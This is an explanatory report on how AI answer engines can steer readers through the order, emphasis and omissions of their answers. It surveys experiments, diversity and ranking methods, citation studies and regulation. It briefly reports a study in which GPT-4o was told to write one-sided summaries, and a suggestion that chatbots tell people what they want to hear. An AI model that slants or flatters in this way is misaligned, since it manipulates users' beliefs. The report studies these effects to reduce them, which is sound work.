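# Answer-engine designs that aim to limit steering by presentation

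## How an answer's order and emphasis move its reader

An answer engine replies to a question with a composed answer, usually built from pages it has retrieved, instead of only a list of links. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results, are one example. Because the answer is much shorter than its source material, the system has to put something first, give some points more room than others and leave most of the material out. Those choices can steer a reader even when every sentence in the answer is true. Steering by presentation means changing a reader's beliefs or choices through order, emphasis, framing or omission, whether or not anyone intends it.

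Researchers and companies have proposed many designs to limit steering by presentation. Some change the material by drawing on more varied sources or including several viewpoints in one answer. Others alternate the order, let the user control the ranking, have two systems argue against each other, publish the ordering rules, attach warnings, or restrict the system's incentive and freedom to steer. Judging any of these designs requires knowing where the influence enters and how to measure it.

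### One question on its way to an answer

Suppose someone types "What should I know about raw milk?" into an answer engine.

The system first works out what to search for. According to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, the Google search engineer Nikola Todorovic has explained that AI Overviews and AI Mode (Google's conversational search) split a complex query into several parallel sub-queries, retrieve results for each and combine them into one answer. For raw milk, the sub-queries might concern nutrition, bacteria and the law. The user may never see these sub-queries, but they determine what the answer covers. If three out of four concern nutrition, most of the text will too. The user's wording also matters, since people who already like raw milk are more likely to ask about its benefits.

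In the next step, retrieval, the system gathers candidate pages for each sub-query, and a page it misses cannot influence the answer. Google tells website owners that the established methods for doing well in ordinary search still apply to its generative features, which suggests that retrieval favors many of the same kinds of pages. An omission at this stage is very hard for a reader to detect, because nothing in the finished answer shows what is missing.

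The system then ranks the candidates. An answer engine has room for material from only a few pages, so it leaves out any page that ranks below the cut. In a list of links, a reader could still scroll down to that page.

A system has the most freedom over emphasis when it writes the answer itself. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) asked the language model GPT-4o to summarize the same twelve mock search results about raw milk in about a hundred words, once highlighting benefits and once highlighting harms. The benefits summary opens with "several potential health benefits" and moves on to digestion, allergies and immunity, while the harms summary opens with "significant health risks" and moves on to E. coli, kidney failure and bird flu.

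Finally, the system lays out the page, placing the answer above, among or beside the links and setting the sources in large or small type. Google's *AI features and your website* describes AI Overviews both as a way to get the gist of a complicated topic and as a starting point for exploring links. Readers who stop at the gist don't benefit from the links, however good they are.

Better engineering cannot remove all the influence of order and emphasis. An answer has to put one sentence first, just as a plain list of links has to put one link first, and a hundred words cannot hold twelve search results. Where the evidence strongly favours one side, giving each side equal space produces false balance, the presentation of positions as equally supported when they are not. Shuffling the items for each reader shares the advantage of the top position among the items over many readers, but each reader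 still sees one particular order.

### Early evidence from ranked links

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson measured how much the order of search results can shift voting preferences in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), which Epstein (2023) reprinted in *America's Digital Shield*, his testimony to the US Senate. Over five experiments, 4,556 undecided voters researched candidates on a mock search engine. In the four American experiments, everyone had access to the same 30 web pages about Australia's 2010 election, but in different orders. Some people saw pages favouring Julia Gillard first, others saw pages favouring Tony Abbott first, and a control group saw a ranking that favoured neither. The main measure, "vote manipulation power", is (x′ − x)/x, where x is the number of people in the slanted groups who would vote for the favoured candidate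 before searching and x′ is the number afterwards. It was 37.1% in a national sample of 2,100 Americans and 10.6% among 2,150 voters in India during the 2014 general election, who knew their candidates well. Because the measure is relative, it can sound larger than the change in the share of voters. In the American sample, 701 of the 1,400 people with slanted rankings chose the favoured candidate beforehand and 961 did so afterwards, a rise from 50% to 69%. That is still a large shift from reordering alone, and about 91% of those people showed no awareness of the slant.

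Later experiments have reproduced all or part of the effect several times, according to *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024), itself a close replication. But the effect does not carry over directly to answer engines. Epstein and Robertson's participants opened the higher results more often and spent longer on them, so the new order changed what they read as well as how prominent it looked. When an answer engine composes an answer, it has already selected the material for the reader. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) came closer to that situation. In its three experiments, 1,736 Americans received a single answer about the candidates from a box above the search results or from a voice assistant.

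### What a generated summary adds

The experiment by Xu and colleagues is a better baseline because it isolates the effect of the generated summary. In April 2025 they recruited 2,004 American adults, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and assigned each to one of four contested health topics (raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food). Every participant saw a mock results page with twelve results in random order, four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral. About a fifth saw only these results. The rest also saw a summary that stressed either benefits or harms, placed either at the top or in the middle of the page. Participants then rated the topic on three six-point scales (bad to good, harmful to beneficial, foolish to wise), which the researchers averaged into one attitude score.

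The summaries used only the headlines and snippets on the page, so they gave readers no information that the control group lacked, but attitudes still shifted. The control group averaged 3.43, compared with 3.81 for people who saw a benefit summary and 3.05 for people who saw a harm summary. Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores, was 0.25 for the upward shift and 0.27 for the downward one. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 puts the average reader of a benefit summary above roughly 60% of the control group. Each shift is small by the usual conventions, but the groups that read opposite summaries of the same page ended up about three quarters of a point apart, which is half a standard deviation.

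Position mattered much less. Moving a summary from the middle to the top changed attitudes by a further 0.15 points if it stressed benefits, a difference that chance could easily explain, and by 0.26 points if it stressed harms, which was statistically significant (d = 0.17). Position had no significant effect on what people intended to do or on the policies they supported.

One likely reason is that position hardly changed how many participants read the summary. Among those shown a benefit summary, 78% reported noticing and reading it when it was at the top of the page and 72% when it was in the middle. For harm summaries, the figures were 77% and 75%. The page was static, with links that did not work, and participants had little to do except read it. Position could matter more on a phone, where the middle of a page may be several screens down.

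Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, found a strong order effect, meaning a difference in belief or choice that comes from an item's position rather than its content. Their 278 participants judged four Amazon products. They rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or a set of actual reviews, and a last time after reading the other. The researchers estimated that an AI summary moved attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when it came after them. Reviews moved attitudes about equally in either position.

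These results conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues controlled the order in which people read the sources and asked for a judgement before showing the second one, so the first could settle an opinion. Xu and colleagues changed only where the text appeared on a page that people could scan in any order. Wang and colleagues also measured how much each source changed the reader's judgement, and a summary that agrees with reviews the reader has just seen can shift a five-point rating only a little further. Together, the experiments suggest that order matters more when it determines what people read before forming a view than when it only determines where the text appears.

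The size of the baseline also needs care, because Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to take one side and had no group that read a balanced summary. Their figure is therefore the effect of deliberate slant. An engine without such an instruction would presumably move people less on average, but the experiment did not test this. Some of the mock claims were also false, so the researchers debriefed the participants who had seen them. Attitudes shifted more consistently than intentions or policy views. Harm summaries also changed intentions (d = 0.21) and policy views (d = 0.23), while benefit summaries on their own changed neither significantly. Participants answered the questions right after reading, so how long the shifts last is unknown.

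Benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI in general. The greater effect on less knowledgeable readers is a concern for any answer engine, since people tend to ask about things they do not know.

### Measuring whether a design works

Studies of designs meant to limit steering report different kinds of results, and much of the disagreement over whether a design "works" comes from treating those results as if they were the same kind.

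Exposure is what a person sees, clicks or reads. It is the easiest thing to measure, since a company can get much of the data from its own logs, and it is what a change of layout or sources affects most directly. Measuring it does not show what the person believes afterwards.

An attitude shift is the change in a person's stated opinion after reading an answer, or the difference from a control group that did not read it. Measuring it means asking people about the topic, since asking whether the answer influenced them is a poor substitute. In the product experiment, AI summaries had more influence than reviews in 27% to 28% of cases, but participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6%. A shift in attitude also does not guarantee a change in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites earlier research in other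 fields where the two did not always correspond.

Accuracy of belief is how closely the reader's view matches what the best evidence supports. It applies only to questions that evidence can at least partly settle, and most studies of political persuasion avoid such questions.

Suppression is the share of an attitude shift that a design removes:

suppression = 1 − (shift with the design ÷ shift without it)

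The term "suppression" follows *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017), which tested alerts and alternating rankings. In an invented example, people rate the safety of raw milk from 0 to 10 and average 5.0. A slanted answer raises the average to 6.0, a shift of 1.0. With a warning next to the answer, the average rises only to 5.4, a shift of 0.4. The warning therefore suppresses 60% of the shift (1 − 0.4/1.0). Suppression is zero if a design doesn't change the shift and negative if it makes the shift larger.

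The formula can also make a small effect of position look large. If moving a summary from the top of the page to the middle counts as a design, the group averages in Xu and colleagues' experiment imply that it suppresses the shift by about a third for benefit summaries (from 0.46 to 0.31 points) and by about half for harm summaries (from 0.51 to 0.26). But both shifts are small and uncertain, and their ratio is more uncertain still, so percentages like these mean little without the underlying shifts. For benefit summaries, the data are compatible with no suppression at all.

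A design can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. An engine might add six varied links under its answer, which widens the range of what is on the screen but leaves opinions unchanged because nobody opens them. Or it might reword a loaded opening sentence so that attitudes shift less, which a log of clicks would miss because the links and clicks stay the same.

A more serious problem is that a warning can suppress an answer's influence and make readers less accurate. If a careful reading of the evidence supports a safety rating of 2 for the raw milk in the invented case, the warning helped there, because it left readers 0.6 points closer to the evidence than the slanted answer alone would have. But the same warning could appear beside a sound answer that would otherwise bring readers from 5.0 down to 3.0. If readers stopped at 4.2 because of the warning, the shift would fall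 from 2.0 to 0.8, leaving them 1.2 points further from the evidence. Suppression is 60% in both cases, so a designer who measured only suppression could not tell whether the warning had made readers more or less accurate.

### Influence worth keeping

An answer engine that never changed anyone's mind would be a bad one. People ask questions partly because they may be wrong, and a good answer should shift a mistaken belief. When the question is whether raw milk is safe, we can use evidence to judge which shifts are improvements. There is no correct rating of a carbon target or a voting system to compare opinions with, but some ways of changing an opinion still seem better than others.

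*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes the deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, as a standard for such questions. The organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them vetted and balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. This standard is attractive because people who disagree about a policy may still agree that deliberation is a fair way to change one's mind about it. If talking to a language model moves opinions in the same directions as deliberation, that counts in the model's favour, and if it doesn't, the reason should be investigated.

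To test the idea, Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting reform, and chatbot behaviour. The researchers had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed one of the policy topics and the rest chatted about travel. The researchers compared the average change in opinion on each proposal with the change in the original poll.

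The two sets of changes were associated, both for the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01) and for those on other policy (p = 0.02). People who had talked about travel showed no such association, so the effect came from discussing the issue rather than from chatting with a machine. The six models had similar effects on participants, even though participants liked some much better than others.

The conversations with models differed from the original polls in their effect on polarisation. In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. After conversations with models it did not narrow (a change of +0.03), and participants' views became slightly more spread out, although the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear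 more than a fellow citizen with opposite politics would, but did not test this.

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models' influence is broadly desirable, but a match in direction with deliberation isn't enough to establish that. A chatbot that gave only the arguments for whichever side deliberation tends to favour would score well on this measure while steering by omission. The standard also depends on human choices, since somebody decides what goes into the briefing material, and it can become outdated. The study left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Its participants also held conversations of about ten minutes, which is very different from glancing at a paragraph above some links.

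Still, unlike suppression, the benchmark provides a reason to prefer one shift to another when no fact settles the matter. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match it, because a model may sometimes inform people better than a poll did. They would rather investigate each large divergence separately, and they are especially concerned about those that materially benefit the company that made the model.

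## Drawing on more varied sources

An answer engine that relies heavily on one publisher inherits that publisher's choice of topics, experts and wording. Designers can reduce this dependence by increasing source diversity, the variety of publishers behind an answer. They do this during retrieval and ranking, before the system writes the answer, so it does not restrict what the answer emphasizes.

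### How a system spreads its sources

Running several related searches for one question, as Google does for AI Overviews, can bring in more publishers. A search about bacteria in raw milk will mostly find health agencies, while a search about raw milk laws will find legislatures and newspapers. The gain depends on how much the searches differ, since six rewordings of "benefits of raw milk" would return mostly the same pages.

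A cruder method is to cap the number of pages from each publisher. If the limit is two and one newspaper holds five of the top eight places, the system keeps the newspaper's two highest-ranked pages and moves other publishers up. This rule is easy to check, but someone has to decide what counts as a publisher. If the system goes by web address, two papers with the same owner count separately, and so do twenty local papers that carry the same agency report.

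Re-ranking by similarity targets the repetition itself. A standard method is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) proposed in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. The system picks documents one at a time. Before each pick it scores every remaining document and takes the one with the highest score:

score = λ × relevance to the question − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest document already chosen

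Relevance and similarity usually come from embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that related texts get similar numbers. The designer sets λ between 0 (only dissimilarity counts) and 1 (ordinary ranking by relevance).

Suppose an engine has room for two of four documents about raw milk. Document A is a health agency's page on bacteria, with a relevance of 0.90. B is a newspaper article that repeats the agency's page, C is a law firm's guide to suing dairies over illness, and D is a cheesemaker's page praising the flavour. Nothing has been selected yet, so the engine ranks by relevance alone and takes A first. It then scores the other three for the second place. At λ = 0.7, B scores 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.325, where 0.85 is its relevance and 0.90 is its similarity to A.

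| Document | Relevance | Similarity to A | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.7 | Score at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (newspaper) | 0.85 | 0.90 | **0.85** | 0.325 | −0.375 |
| C (law firm) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | **0.40** | 0.00 |
| D (cheesemaker) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | **0.05** |

The engine chooses A and B when λ is above 0.8, A and C when it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and A and D when it is below 0.4. The formula does not consider who published a page or which side it takes. At 0.7, the engine replaces B, a near copy of the agency's page, with C, the law firm's guide. This adds a new publisher and a new subject, but the guide would also put a reader off raw milk. At 0.3, the engine includes D, the only favourable page, because it covers a different subject, but D is also the least relevant of the four.

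λ has no agreed value. Carbonell and Goldstein suggested starting a search at about 0.3 to survey a subject, then moving to about 0.7 to focus on the important parts. In their pilot, four of five undergraduates chose MMR over plain relevance for a search task, without knowing how either ranking worked. *Paper Circle* (2026), which describes a system for finding research papers, uses 0.8, 0.65 or 0.5 depending on how widely the user wants to look.

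Many developers probably never make the choice. Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding the Right Balance* that two widely used toolkits for building retrieval systems, LangChain and LlamaIndex, include MMR but leave it off by default and give no guidance on when to turn it on.

Leaving diversification off is often reasonable. One question used by Brouillette and colleagues required two Wikipedia articles, "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". Plain relevance ranking returned the honours lists for five different years. MMR at λ = 0.5 kept the 1925 list, then selected pages on Edward VII, George Champagne and two other people of little relevance. Neither method found "George V". Over many questions, the researchers found that diversifying made answers worse when the candidate pages contained little repetition, but helped when there were many near copies and the question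 needed several separate pieces of evidence. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) likewise found that MMR consistently lowered ranking quality in collections devoted to one field.

News searches return many near copies, so an answer engine may benefit more from variety than those collections did. But Brouillette and colleagues chose to count variety as useful only if it improved the answer. On a contested question, a designer might want variety for its own sake, even at some loss of relevance, and would then need other evidence that readers benefit.

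### How concentrated sourcing is now

*AI's got news for you* (2026), by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, examined which news outlets answer engines cite. Researchers put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews and analysed more than 2,500 links. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, reports that another language model generated the queries at random, on topics from politics to sport, and that the researchers ran them in October and November 2025. Tobitt also reports that they counted only citations within the text of an answer, and counted a repeated link once. Google produced an AI Overview for 61 of the 100 queries.

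On average, a single brand received 34% of each tool's journalistic citations. The table combines the shares of links that Tobitt reports with the shares of answers in IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), the study's press release.

| Tool | Most-cited news outlet | Share of news links | Share of answers citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |
| Google Gemini | The Guardian | 37% | 53% |
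| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% | 58% |

The two measures can rank answer engines differently. ChatGPT gave its top outlet the smallest share of links but cited it in the largest share of answers. A cap of one link per publisher in each answer could lower that outlet's share of links, but the outlet could still appear in every answer. Limiting one publisher's reach across a population of readers therefore requires measuring it across answers.

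Re-ranking could not have fixed the most striking gap in the results either, because MMR and caps can only choose among pages that the system is allowed, or at least able, to retrieve. The BBC, which IPPR describes as Britain's most popular and trusted news outlet, never appeared in ChatGPT or Gemini. It has tried to stop AI companies from collecting its pages, and an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* said that the company respects that choice. The Guardian, by contrast, has a licensing agreement with OpenAI.

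IPPR calls the experiment small-scale and warns that the sources a tool uses can change overnight. The 34% figure also doesn't show whether a page of ordinary search results would be less concentrated. Still, other research also suggests that AI tools draw heavily on a few outlets. Interface's *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026), a policy brief from a European think tank, cites a finding that ten outlets receive 80% of news mentions in AI Overviews. The University of Sydney's *Australian journalism 'sidelined' in AI-generated news summaries on Copilot, research shows* describes an analysis of 434 news summaries from Microsoft's Copilot, in which a user in Australia got news from CNN, the BBC and America's ABC. The Australian outlets that did appear were mostly large ones.

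If one outlet covers a subject more accurately than the rest, a cap on articles per outlet can make an answer more varied but less reliable by replacing that outlet's third article with a weaker page. The case for spreading sources is stronger when an outlet leads because of a contract or a technical block than when it leads because its reporting is better.

### Duties in law

Several European laws deal with media diversity, but they mostly regulate how companies treat publishers and users, and do not require an answer to draw on a minimum range of sources.

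Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, covers "media intermediaries", including search engines. An intermediary with a particularly strong influence on the visibility of journalism may not discriminate against journalistic content, either by systematically departing from its own published criteria without good reason or by using those criteria to obstruct an outlet systematically and unfairly. A results page drawn entirely from one publisher could comply with this rule. The treaty also defines an intermediary as a service that gathers, selects and presents other people's journalism without combining it into an overall offering. A list of links fits that definition well, but an engine that merges five articles into one text fits it less clearly. Interface's brief reports no decision under the treaty about AI answers, but it deals with EU and UK law and does not examine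 German media law.

Article 20 of the European Media Freedom Act gives users the right to change the settings, including the defaults, of any device or interface that controls access to media services providing programmes. This right suits smart televisions much better than written answers, and users could exercise it to narrow their range of sources as easily as to widen it. The article does not apply until May 2027.

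The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to addressing the problem. As Interface explains, it obliges Google to assess risks to media freedom and pluralism before launching a new feature. A coalition of media organisations and campaign groups has filed a complaint about AI Overviews based on this duty with Germany's Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the act, arguing that the feature threatens media diversity. Even a successful complaint might not produce a rule about sources, because a duty to assess a risk does not specify which remedy the company should adopt.

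Competition authorities have also begun examining AI Overviews. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' material in them. In January 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began consulting on requirements that Google rank content fairly within AI Overviews and credit the publishers it uses. It also proposed letting publishers withdraw from AI Overviews without losing their place in ordinary search. That would give publishers more control, but it could narrow the range of sources for readers, for example if the BBC, the outlet AI Overviews cite most, withdrew.

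IPPR would rather bring publishers in by paying them. It proposes public money for an AI news service led by the BBC and collective licensing deals that include a wide range of outlets, along with standard "nutrition labels" for AI news. Interface suggests judging such measures partly by whether AI Overviews draw on a wider variety of outlets, but it does not set a target.

### From varied sources to varied claims

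Answers that draw on more publishers should have more varied content, and there is some evidence that they do. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) had 27 systems respond to 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, including nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall. A language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims with the same meaning.

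The researchers scored each set of claims with Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists use for species. The formula is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each group's share of all claims. The score is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety, so four equally common claims score 4. If one claim makes up 97% of the total and three others make up 1% each, the score is about 1.2.

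For comparison, the researchers scored the claims on up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic. These web pages averaged 3,110, while GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621. The web pages scored at least 18.7% higher, which means GPT-5 scored about 15.7% lower. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026), a news report on the study, reverses the comparison by describing chatbots as 18.7% less diverse. The real gap is probably larger, because the web sample captured less of the full range of claims than the models' samples did.

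Retrieval closed part of the gap between systems answering from memory and the web pages themselves. The researchers' statistical model puts systems answering from memory at about 940 points on average. Giving the same systems web pages to work from added about 657 points, roughly 30% of the gap. Retrieval also helped more on topics from countries whose search results were more varied, with a correlation of 0.73 across 13 groups of topics. This is consistent with varied sources producing varied claims, although a correlation across so few groups is weak evidence of a cause.

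These scores describe the answers that many people would see collectively, so 200 people could each get a narrow answer even if the 200 answers together scored well. Wright and colleagues also built their own retrieval system, so the results may not apply to commercial answer engines. A false claim raises the score as much as a true one, so the researchers say that factual accuracy and relevance need separate attention.

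### Ten publishers, one position

Varied claims can still all support one side. Viewpoint diversity is variety in the positions an answer presents, regardless of who published them, and neither a count of publishers nor a similarity score measures it. Ten newspapers can report a health agency's warning about raw milk in different ways, and even give ten different reasons for avoiding it. Those articles would do well under MMR because their texts have little in common.

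Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested how well content diversity substitutes for balance. For 210 contested questions, they added accurate documents that argued only one side to the system's collection. The system then selected five documents for each answer, using MMR in one version and a quota of two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral in another. A separate language model judged which side each answer took.

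MMR produced less slanted answers than taking the five most relevant documents. But when the added documents argued against a proposal, answers under MMR leaned clearly further against it than answers under the quota, even though MMR had let in slightly fewer of the added documents. The slant therefore depended on the whole mix of positions, not just on how many one-sided documents got in. When the added documents argued in favour, the difference between the two methods was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment had no human readers, so it cannot show how much either method would change anyone's opinion.

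### Links that few readers open

Most readers do not check an answer's sources, though a varied list could still help those who do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports on the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. According to the passages quoted in TheWrap's *Google's AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half*, people clicked a link inside the AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary, and an ordinary result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

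Newer figures come from Google's Search Console, a tool for website owners that now reports clicks from AI features. In Search Engine Journal's *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, the consultant Nati Elimelech compares click rates for ten sites over the 30 days ending on 28 November 2026. People clicked 2.7% of the time when a site appeared in an AI feature and 7.1% of the time across all web search. Google, however, reports that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI features get a higher click rate there than from Search overall. Both can be true because Google counts every site equally, while Elimelech gave more weight to sites that appear more often.

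Click-through rates vary widely between sites. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* found a combined rate of 0.15% across more than ten sites, but individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%, and one site accounted for most of the appearances. Lily Ray, a search specialist, looked at more than 30 sites and found the highest rates on pages where people had a task to complete, such as entering a giveaway or paying a bill. The lowest were on definitions, quotations and other content that an answer can easily replace. People who only want information therefore seem the least likely to open a source, and an answer's emphasis is most likely to affect them.

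These rates are not directly comparable with Pew's. Search Console counts clicks each time a site appears, so an answer with six links has six chances of a click, whereas Pew counted visits to a results page. Survey figures are higher still. In Search Engine Journal's *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers*, half of daily users of AI search features report clicking through to a cited source. People can truthfully say that they click on sources even if they do so on very few searches, so the logs are better evidence of how often people click.

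Because so few readers click through to the sources, source diversity can influence most of them only through the text of the answer. The writing stage can easily undo that diversity. For example, GPT-4o wrote opposite summaries of the same balanced results when Xu and colleagues instructed it to.

No known experiment isolates the effect of source diversity on readers' attitudes. Experiments that broaden search results usually change which positions appear on the page, so they test viewpoint diversity. A direct test could show two groups the same slanted answer, word for word, with links to one publisher for the first group and to six for the second. If the second group's attitudes shifted less, the variety of names would have protected readers from the slant. Their attitudes might equally shift more, because six publishers behind one claim can look like independent agreement. A second experiment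 could have the engine write its answer from one publisher's pages or from six, with the same balance of positions in both sets. Only this experiment would show whether using more publishers affects readers' beliefs by changing the answer itself.

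## Alternating or randomising the order

An answer engine can also keep the same material and change only its order. The aim is to stop the same side from always coming first, or to present the other side soon afterwards.

### Three ways to share the top place

Alternation takes one item from each side in turn. For raw milk, a page about benefits would come first, then a page about harms. The system has to know which side each page supports. The method also suits a question with two sides better than one with five. Alternation still gives an advantage to whichever side leads. Suppose the second result gets half as much attention as the first, the third gets a third as much, and so on. In a list of six with the three favourable pages on top, the favourable side gets 75% of the attention. Alternation reduces this only to 63%. Choosing the leading side at random for each reader removes the remaining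 advantage on average across readers, but not for each individual reader.

Shuffling puts the material in a new random order for each reader. It needs no judgement about sides, and it stops a system from using the order to signal its own preference. But it does not correct an imbalance in the material. If eight of ten retrieved pages praise raw milk, about 80% of readers will see a page of praise first, and only about one in ten will see the most useful page first.

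Stochastic ranking is a compromise between shuffling and ranking by relevance. The system draws the order at random but weights the draw so that more relevant items come first more often. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) describes such a policy as a probability distribution over all possible orders. Uniform shuffling is the special case in which every order is equally likely.

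Researchers use stochastic ranking to pursue "fairness of exposure", the principle that each item should get attention in proportion to its merit. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) takes merit to mean relevance to the query. *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (2019) defines exposure as the probability that a user examines an item, averaged over all the orders the system might draw:

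exposure of item i = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ × vⱼ

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that item i appears in position j, and vⱼ is the probability that a reader examines the item in position j. The order is fair in this sense if exposure divided by merit is the same for every item.

In a simple example, two pages have relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.6, every reader looks at the first position, and half also look at the second. Ranking by relevance gives the pages exposures of 1.0 and 0.5, a ratio of two to one, although the better page is only one and a half times as relevant. If the system puts the better page first for 80% of readers, its exposure is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The other page gets 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so both exposures match the relevance scores. Exposure can't always be proportional to relevance, however. If the weaker page scored 0.3, proportional exposure would require a ratio of three to one,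 but always putting the better page first gives only two to one.

*Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) argues that documents of comparable relevance should get comparable exposure, which prevents a small early lead from growing as popular pages attract more attention. The drawback is that some readers see a less relevant page first. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) proves that equalising exposure in this way can still distribute its benefits unfairly, because some items might do much better in the positions given to another item.

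All of this protects the pages and therefore their publishers, but the formula has no term for what readers come to believe. Its treatment of merit could help avoid false balance, because a poorly supported claim need not come first as often as a well-supported one. But relevance is a poor measure of evidence, and a designer who replaced it with a score for evidence would have to decide how strong each side's case is. Alternation avoids that decision by treating the sides as equals, which is reasonable for two election candidates but much less reasonable for a dispute over whether raw milk is safe.

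### Slanted, labelled and alternated results

The main evidence for alternation comes from Epstein and colleagues, who repeated the mock-search experiment just before Britain's 2015 election with David Cameron and Ed Miliband as the candidates. They used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to recruit 3,600 people in 39 countries, about 86% of them American. Four raters scored real web pages for slant, and the researchers kept the 15 pages that most favoured each man. Participants read short biographies and chose a candidate, then spent up to 15 minutes with the 30 results and chose again.

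A third of the participants saw the pages ranked from most to least favourable to Cameron, a third saw the reverse order, and a third saw pages favouring each candidate in alternation. The researchers also varied the alerts across three experiments of 1,200 people each. In one, participants saw no alert. In another, they saw a banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured, or stating that it favoured neither. In the third, they saw the banner and a mark beside each result showing which candidate it favoured.

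The first column of figures below shows vote manipulation power, the percentage rise in the number of people choosing the favoured candidate. The last two columns come from the paper's counts of people who switched. "Net movement" is the share who switched towards the favoured candidate minus the share who switched away.

| Results page | Vote manipulation power | Suppression | Net movement | Switched either way |
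|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted, no alert | 39.0% | – | 19.1 points | 26% |
| Slanted, banner | 22.1% | 43% | 11.0 points | 19% |
| Slanted, banner and marks | 13.8% | 65% | 6.5 points | 19% |
| Alternating, no alert | not given | 83% (from net movement) | 3.3 points, to Miliband | 23% |

The banner alone suppressed the effect by 43% (1 − 22.1/39.0), and the detailed alert suppressed it by 65% (1 − 13.8/39.0). Both reductions are well beyond chance, and the detailed alert worked significantly better than the banner. People who saw the detailed alert also clicked more and stayed longer around the sixteenth result, where the marks showed the slant switching to the other candidate.

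Noticing the slant did not protect people who saw no alert. Only 8.1% of them showed any awareness of it, and the vote manipulation power was 67.9% among those who did, compared with 36.8% among the rest. The researchers suggest that people may read a slanted ranking as an endorsement unless they are told to distrust it. Other researchers have since tested many more labels and warnings.

In an earlier report on this research, *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein and Robertson (2016) say that alternation is the only way they have found to suppress the effect completely. They compare it to an equal-time rule, like the American requirement that broadcasters offer rival candidates equal airtime. They say search companies could adopt alternation voluntarily or legislators could impose it.

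"Completely" needs some qualification, because alternation was the control condition in this experiment. If the shift is measured against the control group, alternation suppresses 100% of it by definition. Comparing people's choices before and after the search is a fairer test. Of the 400 people who saw alternating results without an alert, 52 switched to Miliband and 39 to Cameron, a net movement of 13 people, or 3.3 percentage points, towards Miliband. Their average preference moved from 0.24 to 0.02 on a scale from −5 (Miliband) to +5 (Cameron). The slanted rankings moved the average by 1.00 towards Cameron and 1.82 towards Miliband.

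The small remaining shift may not come from the order. Chance could easily produce a split of 52 to 39, and the shift was towards Miliband, although the alternating list leaned slightly towards Cameron by the researchers' measure. The pages favouring Miliband may have been more persuasive, which the researchers suggest as a reason why the ranking slanted towards him had the larger effect. Alternation therefore removed most of the net shift, and perhaps all of the part due to order.

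The researchers describe their results as an upper bound on what slanted rankings can do to undecided voters. They used the most slanted pages they could find, and most of their participants had no stake in a British election. Alternating the order would have a smaller effect on a less slanted ranking.

### Whether rank matters once people have read the pages

Alternation could work by changing which pages people open, or by changing how much weight they give to each page they read. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) attributes the search engine manipulation effect to people being more likely both to read higher-ranked documents and to trust them. In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Draws, Tintarev and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations.

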